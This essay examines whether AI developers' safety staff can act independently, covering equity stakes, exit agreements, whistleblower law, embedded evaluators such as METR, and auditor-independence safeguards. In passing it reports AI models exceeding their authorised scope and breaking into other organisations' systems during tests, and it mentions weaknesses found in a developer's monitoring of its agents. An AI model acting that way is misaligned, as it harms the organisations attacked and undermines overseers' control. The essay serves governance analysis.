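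Later that month OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it performed poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, and that OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

After Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

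GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest of these examples, because OpenAI gave up a planned release while competitors were launching models. The decision shows that bad test results can change what a company does, and it is evidence against the view that the July reorganisation left OpenAI's safety staff powerless.

But the delay doesn't show that they were independent, because nobody outside the company knows who proposed it or whether any executive opposed it. Executives concerned only with sales might also have supported it. After the attack on Hugging Face, another model that broke into other companies' systems could have harmed OpenAI more than a late release. Altman had also signalled that the company would not go ahead with its stock market listing for the time being, which removed one reason to hurry.

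Anthropic's record raises the same problem. Replying to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, Amodei listed safety measures that had cost it money, including strict biological safeguards and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these choices came at a substantial cost. Calvin points to the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally, which Anthropic dropped from its policy in 2026, a change Amodei defends as necessary for flexibility. As with the six-week delay described earlier, a pause chosen by Anthropic's leaders is weak evidence of whether the Responsible Scaling Officer could impose one.

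A disagreement between a safety team and executives would be more informative about the team's power than an agreement. Suppose the safety teams at two companies each find ten models that need more work, and executives also want to delay eight of them. A team that always defers to executives will get eight delays, and a team that can overrule them will get ten. The results differ only for the other two models, and at the company whose team defers, those will look like ordinary releases.

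## Shares held by AI safety staff

Safety staff may also agree with executives because a delay would cost both groups money. Frontier AI developers pay many employees partly in shares, including the people who test models and can ask for more time.

### How staff get shares and sell them

AI developers mostly grant shares as options or restricted stock units. An option lets an employee buy a share later at a price fixed when she receives the option, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of a whole share. Both vest, meaning they become hers, as she stays with the company. Most of Anthropic's stock units vest over four years, and they also depended on the company's stock market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026).

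Staff at a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges it. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a 2025 Anthropic buyback in which people with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million per person. In April 2026, selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Seven months later, the same shares could have sold for more than three times as much.

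Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day. It reported selling 1.127 billion shares, including the extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting options and other rights to shares. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and at $87.64 two trading days later (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

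The listing gave staff a market for their shares, but they can sell only in stages. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. The founders' main restriction lasts until the results for the third quarter of 2027 or for a year, whichever is sooner. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* adds that the founders will be able to transfer up to 29% of their restricted shares by May 2027 at the latest.

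After those first two chances to sell, most staff will have to set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will then wait 60 days before a sale goes through, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. These rules make insider trading harder, but a safety lead who gets a bad test result also can't reduce her stake before deciding what to do about it.

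### How much they own

The prospectus doesn't disclose what most individual employees hold. Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September, including $73 billion on vested options, according to *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Divided equally among the 5,300 staff, the $119 billion would be about $22 million each. But some of it belongs to people who have left, and the company had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so early staff probably own far more than recent recruits. Options granted up to 2023 and still outstanding at the end of that year let holders buy shares for an average of 52 cents.

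Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 598 employees other than the founders each hold at least $100 million in shares. The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees could have at least $1 million in vested shares. Reuters could not verify either figure.

We know more about the founders' shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reproduces their holdings from the prospectus, which lists Jared Kaplan as holding about 242 million shares, worth $20 billion at the listing price. Kaplan appears to have been the Responsible Scaling Officer as recently as February. Christopher Olah, who leads research into how the company's models work internally, holds about the same number.

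### What a delay costs a safety lead

Suppose a safety lead holds $20 million in shares and wants to delay a release by two months. If she expects the delay to cut the company's value by 2%, she expects to lose $400,000. If she also has an annual bonus of $200,000, losing all of it would cost her half as much. The company could base her bonus entirely on the quality of her reviews, but the value of her shares would still depend on the value of the company.

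The table shows her loss for other holdings and other falls in the share price.

| Value of shares held | Price falls 0.1% | Price falls 2% | Price falls 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| $20 million | $20,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| $100 million | $100,000 | $2 million | $4 million |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $400 million | $800 million |

It isn't clear which column is realistic. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate, two months of sales would bring in about $11 billion in revenue and $1.2 billion in profit, and that profit is less than 0.1% of the company's value. Investors would value the company 2%, or $30 billion, lower only if they feared that competitors would win customers and keep them.

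Investors do seem to care when a company's models fall behind. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower growth that quarter partly on models that had fallen behind their rivals, and says prediction markets lowered their estimate of the company's value by about 4% on the news. But the prospectus had disclosed that Anthropic was delaying a model, and investors still asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. The delay may still have lowered the share price.

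### Do the shares sway her?

The argument that owning shares compromises safety staff has three premises: their stakes are large, the value of those stakes changes with release decisions, and this sways their judgement.

The first premise is probably true of senior and early staff at Anthropic. How much the shares matter depends on their size relative to the rest of a person's wealth. In the example, a safety lead with $20 million in shares and little else loses about 2% of her wealth, while one who has already moved most of her money elsewhere would hardly notice the loss.

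Whether the second premise holds depends on the decision. Delaying a minor update by a week won't move the share price, but holding back the company's best model for three months might. The people with the most influence over such releases also tend to have the largest holdings.

The third premise is the hardest to establish, and it appears that no published study has tested it among AI safety staff. Pay linked to the share price made internal auditors more lenient in one experiment, but owning shares outright did not. People in the bias experiments described earlier favoured their own side even on flat pay, so a safety lead without shares might also favour a release. I think the premise is probably true to some degree, mainly because a release decision often depends on a judgement, such as whether the testers tried hard enough, that even a small bias can change.

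### Would a catastrophe ruin her too?

A safety lead who holds shares has a financial reason to prevent a catastrophe that would ruin the company and make them worthless, but that reason can be too small to outweigh what she loses from a delay. In the example, a delay that removes a 0.1% chance of losing her entire $20 million saves her $20,000 on average and costs her $400,000. She comes out ahead only if the delay removes a chance of more than 2%. If the accident would cut the share price by 30% instead of destroying the company, the delay has to remove a chance of nearly 7%.

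Harm to other people lowers the value of a safety employee's shares only as far as it costs the company money through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers, and the employee may have sold many of the shares before the harm appears.

A safety lead could die in a catastrophe herself. But US transport officials value a life saved at a little over $13 million when they assess safety measures, which makes a 0.1 percentage point cut in her chance of dying worth about $13,000 to her. Most people with $20 million would pay more than that, and she probably also cares about her family and strangers. That concern for others, rather than their shares, is a good reason to trust some safety leads.

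### Can one person move the price?

An ordinary engineer or junior safety researcher has little effect on the share price of a company worth $1.5 trillion, so her shares give her little reason to work harder or to cut corners. If a safety researcher has a 5% chance of changing a release decision, and the change would reduce the value of her shares by $20,000, speaking up costs her $1,000 on average.

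The reply doesn't work for the few people who can stop a release, since a single decision of theirs can move the share price. Even the junior researcher has colleagues whose shares would lose value. A 2% fall would cost Anthropic's option holders about $2.4 billion in total, and she may not want to be known as the person who caused it.

### What if she gives the money away?

Many Anthropic staff plan to give away some of their shares. Canelakes reports that about half of them take part in a donation programme in which the company matches longer-serving employees' pledges three to one and newer employees' pledges one to one. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged shares worth about $23 billion.

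Pledging shares to charity reduces a safety lead's own stake, but it can increase the total she cares about. If she pledges half of her $20 million in shares and Anthropic matches the pledge three for one, she keeps $10 million and $40 million goes to charity.

| | Shares | Loss if the price falls 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Without a pledge, her own | $20 million | $400,000 |
| With a pledge, her own | $10 million | $200,000 |
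| With a pledge, her charities' | $40 million | $800,000 |

If she believes that $5,000 given to a malaria charity saves a life, she could think of the delay as 160 lives lost. A generous person may find that harder to dismiss than a loss of her own money, and she is less likely to see it as a conflict of interest.

The founders have pledged 80% of their shares, a portion worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Even if Kaplan keeps his pledge, a 2% fall in the share price would cost him about $80 million.

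### Could a developer hire safety staff without shares?

A developer that offered no shares could lose its best safety researchers to a competitor, because equity is part of the standard offer, even for support staff. In a 2024 advertisement for an administrative job with a salary of $140,000 to $190,000, Anthropic promised that equity would be "a major component of the total compensation".

But as with bonuses at banks, a company can change the form of pay without cutting the amount. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Giving 200 safety staff $2 million each a year in cash instead of shares would cost $400 million, or 0.3% of those holdings. A small start-up couldn't afford that, and no plausible salary could have matched an option to buy $83 shares for 52 cents. But now that the company is listed, a new recruit in December 2026 gets shares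 at roughly their market price, so cash is a much closer substitute.

### Jacob Coxon and OpenAI's exit agreements

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he was worried about AI safety. He had worked there for four months, and employees' shares do not vest in the first six. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*), though he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

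He didn't report a breach of the rules, although the interview's headline calls him a whistleblower. By Mills's paraphrase, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

His OpenAI equity could raise doubts about his motives, since a warning that hurt only Anthropic might help OpenAI. But he was warning about the whole industry, and a general slowdown would probably reduce OpenAI's value too.

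Coxon's resignation shows that unvested shares don't stop everyone from leaving. If he had a grant worth $4 million over four years (an invented figure), waiting two more months would have brought him $500,000. His case doesn't show how common such resignations are, because people who stay quiet until their shares vest don't say so in interviews.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and that its documents at the time allowed it to cancel the vested equity of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, didn't sign, though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

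Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Within days the company told former staff that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism. Since January 2026, California law has barred large AI developers from using contracts to stop safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

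The reversal removed an explicit threat, but a private company still has some power over former staff because it decides who may take part in a share sale. Once a company's shares trade publicly and the restrictions on sales expire, former staff can sell without its permission. OpenAI wasn't planning to list before 2027, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz.

### People who may not own shares

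Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rules, an accounting firm isn't independent of an audit client if a member of the audit team owns even one of the client's shares, whether or not the share has influenced anyone. The rule also covers the auditors' spouses and dependants, those who supervise the audit and the other partners in the lead partner's office. All these people may usually invest in a diversified fund that owns the client's shares.

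Auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit, so investors don't have to judge how much money it would take to influence a particular auditor. Under the same rule, almost no safety lead at an AI developer could sign off a release. The comparison is a little unfair, because an auditor can invest in thousands of companies that her firm doesn't audit and loses little by avoiding a client's shares. The ban also leaves a large conflict of interest, since the client still pays the audit firm's fees. And it doesn't apply to internal auditors, whose position is closer to a safety lead's.

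Anthropic applies a similar ban to the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whom Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls "financially disinterested trustees". The special shares that let them elect directors carry no right to money.

However, the trustees influence release decisions only indirectly. They elect the directors, who oversee the executives who make those decisions. The restrictions on selling shares also cover directors who aren't founders, which suggests some of them own shares too. The people closest to release decisions, including the chief executive, have the largest stakes.

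### Reducing the stake

Paying safety staff in cash prevents new conflicts of interest from building up, but it doesn't remove the conflict created by shares they already own. At Anthropic, those shares account for most of the conflict among safety staff who joined before 2025.

Requiring safety staff to sell their shares and put the money in a diversified fund reduces their existing holdings, but slowly. The safety lead with $20 million in shares could sell $2 million on the first day of trading and $7 million after the annual results. She would then lose $220,000 if the share price fell 2%, instead of $400,000. The fund may also hold Anthropic shares, but if they made up 5% of it, she would lose only another $9,000.

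Staff who are forced to sell shares they paid almost nothing for owe tax on nearly the whole sale price. American federal officials who have to sell shares to avoid a conflict can defer the tax on their gains if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds. Companies can't offer that, but they could pay staff something for selling earlier than they wanted to.

Kaplan could also reduce his stake without weakening the founders' control. Each founder can sell or give away 98% of the shares they held at the listing before losing a vote in their joint company, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the listing, which was only 1.4% of Kaplan's holding.

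Recusal, in which a person with a conflict of interest steps aside, incurs no tax, but someone else must make the decision. A safety lead's deputy probably has shares as well, and so does the chief executive. Recusal would work better if the decision passed to a director without shares, who would need enough technical help to understand it.

Making safety staff wait longer for their shares to vest keeps their wealth tied to the share price and makes resigning more expensive. If a $4 million grant vests evenly over four years, an employee who leaves after one year gives up $3 million. A longer wait can still seem prudent because a dangerous model may cause harm only years later.

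A fixed sum of delayed cash, which the company could cancel only for misconduct, would avoid the first problem. To avoid the second, the company would have to pay her on the same date even if she had resigned in protest.

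## Safeguards that would make AI risk functions credible

An AI developer could pay its safety staff in cash, protect their jobs and give them a direct line to the board, but outsiders would still have to take its word that these arrangements worked. Bank supervisors can check such arrangements, and several of the banking rules described earlier depend on a form or notice sent to a supervisor, but in most places AI developers have no equivalent authority to notify.

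Banks can recruit from thousands of people who have dealt with loan defaults, whereas few people can judge an AI developer's safety tests. The test results are also harder to share with outsiders, because they could help a competitor or a criminal.

Banking rules that depend on quarterly meetings are too slow for AI releases. Rules that act only after results are known, such as cancelling a bonus when a risk turns out badly, are much less effective when the harm may never appear in the company's accounts. Rules about who appoints, pays and dismisses a bank's head of risk can work much the same way for an AI company's head of safety.

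### What the law requires so far

The nearest equivalent to a bank supervisor for AI companies is the European Union's AI Office, which oversees developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Developers can show that they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which most leading developers signed, though Meta refused. Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to decide who is responsible for each serious risk, who monitors it and who assures the board that the whole process works. The Code suggests a chief audit executive for the assurance role, but Gomez and colleagues point out that companies can choose how to staff and structure it.

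The Code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including suitable incentives and sufficient independence for staff who assess risks, and no retaliation against workers who report serious risks to the authorities. But it doesn't define sufficient independence, so a developer whose safety staff answer to its head of research could claim to provide it. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They say evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

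California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks. If one of them shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This makes it harder for a company to use a pretext for dismissal than it is under the GDPR. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

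The protection covers reports that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill more than 50 people in a single incident. A safety lead who tells the chief executive that a model could help terrorists spread a disease is probably protected. She may not be protected if she writes that the testers had only four days and nobody knows what the model can do, although safety leads probably have to give that kind of warning more often.

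Illinois has gone further on audits. From January 2028, its SB 315 will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But the developer still hires the auditor, and a compliance audit shows only whether a company followed the rules that apply to it. A good result means little if those rules are weak.

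State laws may not last either. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of those laws. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the one-page document doesn't set out how the evaluations should work. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump has called it "morally binding".

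Anthropic added external review to its safety policy in February 2026. In certain circumstances, outside experts without major conflicts of interest must read a Risk Report with few or no redactions and publicly review its reasoning. No model was subject to this requirement at the time, though the company was already running trial reviews. According to Anthropic, an April update gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The May update listed no change to these powers.

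The trust can now block a friendly reviewer, but the company still proposes the names, so trustees who reject two candidates can't simply appoint a third. Stokel-Walker notes that the founders also helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar he interviewed, thought this could either help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence.

None of these laws and promises appears to limit who may dismiss an AI developer's head of safety or set her pay. The bans on retaliation come closest, but they apply only if the company acted because she reported something. A European bank, by contrast, needs its board's approval to dismiss its head of compliance.

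### Adapting the banks' rules

A developer could have its head of safety report to a board committee that includes no executives, as a bank can with its head of risk. The committee would have to be able to meet at a few days' notice. An outside evaluator could take the place of a bank supervisor and compare what the head of safety wrote with what the committee received. Executives could still avoid this check by persuading the head of safety to drop a concern before writing it down.

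The same committee could promise to pay her only a fixed cash sum, and the auditors that Illinois requires could check the payroll against that promise if the state asked them to. The promise would have to cover every kind of payment, or the chief executive could give her a one-off award after a smooth launch.

Rules on removal are harder to adapt from banking. The Basel Committee asks banks to announce a chief risk officer's departure and discuss it with their supervisor. An AI developer can make the announcement on its own. In place of the discussion with a supervisor, it could let every departing head of safety talk privately with its trust, its safety committee or an outside evaluator. A rule that covered only dismissal would have missed every change to OpenAI's preparedness team, so the rule should also apply when a head of safety loses staff, duties or her reporting line.

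If a company bans its head of safety from holding other jobs and publishes that person's name and duties, outsiders can check compliance without relying on a supervisor. But the chief science officer could give the title to a junior colleague who approves whatever he recommends, so outsiders would also need to know whom the head of safety reports to and whether she can stop a release.

Safety staff who work inside research teams could report to a central safety head, as embedded risk officers now do at Wells Fargo. A bank's supervisor might reopen some of those officers' files. At an AI developer, an evaluator with enough access could rerun a random sample of tests, provided that researchers had kept records of both failed and successful runs.

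Restrictions on where risk staff can work next are the safeguard that suits AI companies worst, because few people would agree to review research if doing so barred them from research jobs for a long time. A developer could instead publish where its former safety leads went to work, and require board approval for any safety lead's move to a team they had reviewed in the past year. Informal job promises would still be hard to detect.

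Cash pay and compulsory share sales can carry over to AI companies if somebody checks the holdings. Anthropic already requires outside evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the company, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic doesn't apply that standard to the executives who decide on releases.

### Evaluators with desks at the company

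In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access and publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters (in a report carried by The Indian Express) that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

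Ten days later Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted text.

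Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to evaluators. The last exclusion could matter a great deal, because an evaluator who can't see the architecture might miss the kind of problem that OpenAI's dismissed safety researchers reportedly raised.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. A favourable review from one of them is therefore weaker evidence than the same review from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

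Evaluators also need the developer's staff to talk freely. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews. One measure under discussion in the industry would instead have a developer's employees observe the evaluators, but engineers are unlikely to describe a manager's shortcuts in front of a colleague.

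Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or nearly 900 per evaluator, though many have little to do with model risk. Bank examiners also have legal authority, and a bank can't choose or remove them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can decline to renew the arrangement.

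METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much evaluators depend on a developer's goodwill. METR worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They took no payment, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

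The investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted nonpublic information. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

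*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under nondisclosure agreements, that did not provide meaningful oversight. METR now publishes detailed reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports. METR (2026) issued two versions of one review, the second accounting for changes that Anthropic was expected to make to its report. In October, METR's *Updates* reported that a METR staff member and a Redwood colleague had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

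### The dispute over METR's funding

METR says it doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. It relies mainly on other donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Developers do give it free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

The next month the newsletter writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR's funding could be traced back to Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports his argument without verifying it. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Bass says this wealth helps fund the philanthropic organisations Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Forbes put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which would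 be worth up to $12 billion at the listing price if the percentage hadn't changed.

Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR states in its conflict policy that it has never received payment for assessments that identify a company. Its public list of donors names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though the list is incomplete. The list does include money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

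Some of METR's supporters may gain when Anthropic does well, but that doesn't show that they want lenient reviews. A philanthropist who worries about AI may want a harsh reviewer even if it costs his foundation money. Protos reports no case in which a donor influenced a finding. METR's need for access is a better-documented weakness, because its own investigators said that this need had affected a report.

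Personal ties are another concern. METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). METR began as a team at a research centre led by Paul Christiano and separated from it in 2023. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few people able to do the work.

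Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated. Donations may not fund enough evaluators to cover every developer. But if each developer pays its own evaluator, an evaluator that writes a critical report could lose its next contract.

### Auditors who don't depend on their clients

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a way to pay auditors without letting their clients control them. Factories in the study had to have auditors measure their pollution, and each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. The trial randomly moved about half of the 473 factories to a different system for two years.

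Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random instead of letting the factories choose them. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent staff repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit. Factories under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories cut the most.

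The Gujarat trial provides unusually good evidence because the researchers chose at random which factories faced the new audit system. But they changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much randomly assigning auditors would achieve without repeat measurements. Measuring a chimney's emissions twice is also easier than judging whether an AI safety test was thorough, and Gujarat had a regulator that could act on the audit reports.

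A similar scheme for AI could collect a levy from developers and have a public body assign evaluators from an approved list. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would have raised about $17 million from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. With only a few qualified evaluators, random assignment would offer less protection than it did in Gujarat. Developers might also need the right to reject an evaluator for a stated security reason. Illinois could use its audit law to try this by having the state choose the auditor.

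Keeping an evaluator's tests secret from the developer is partly a technical problem. In a pilot that MINT Research describes, Google DeepMind staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which makes it harder for a company to prepare its model for the test. AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues that credible audits also need deep, secure access to non-public information. A developer could still weaken an audit by delaying that access until just before a release.

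### Comparing the safeguards

The last column of the table covers only what is publicly known.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence | Way round it | Present adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee appoints and appraises the head of safety | Her superior controls her | Mixed: some bank studies favour active committees, but auditors in experiments softened reports to them | Executives settle disputes before the committee hears of them | OpenAI's committee can halt releases; no known power over this appointment |
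| Board approval and an outside interview before she leaves or loses duties | Dismissal or sidelining | Weak: cases and models | Paid exit or gradual budget cuts | None known |
| Fixed cash pay that the committee sets | Bonuses that reward approval | Moderate: experiments, mostly on people who take risks | One-off awards | None known |
| No research or product job | Judging her own work | Weak: cases and legal practice | A junior officer who defers to executives | Not at Anthropic when its chief science officer held the post |
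| Central reporting and random repeat tests | Adopting the researchers' outlook | Good for a separate check on mortgages; little on embedding | Leaving failed tests out of the records | Unclear |
| Waiting period before joining a team she reviewed | Hope of a job there | Moderate: small experiments | Informal promises | None known |
| Cash in place of shares, and compulsory sales | Delays that cost her money | Mixed: few experiments | New grants under another name | Anthropic's trustees and outside evaluators |
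| Outside evaluators with a right to publish | Outsiders can't see internal judgements | Weak: too new to assess | Redactions or ending access | METR at Anthropic; pledged by OpenAI |
| Central payment and random assignment of auditors | Auditors depend on their clients | Strong, but from one trial on pollution | Delaying access | None known |

An outsider can check some of this without seeing any secrets:

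- Does the company name its head of safety and list her other jobs?
- How long did the last three serve, and where did they go?
- Do evaluators report what they asked to see and didn't get?
- Does an evaluator who published criticism still have access a year later?
- How many days passed between the finished risk assessment and the release?
- Has the company ever disclosed a disagreement between its head of safety and its chief executive, and who prevailed?

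Companies will rarely volunteer an answer to the last question. An embedded evaluator could report each year how many such disagreements occurred and how each one ended, without describing the models involved.
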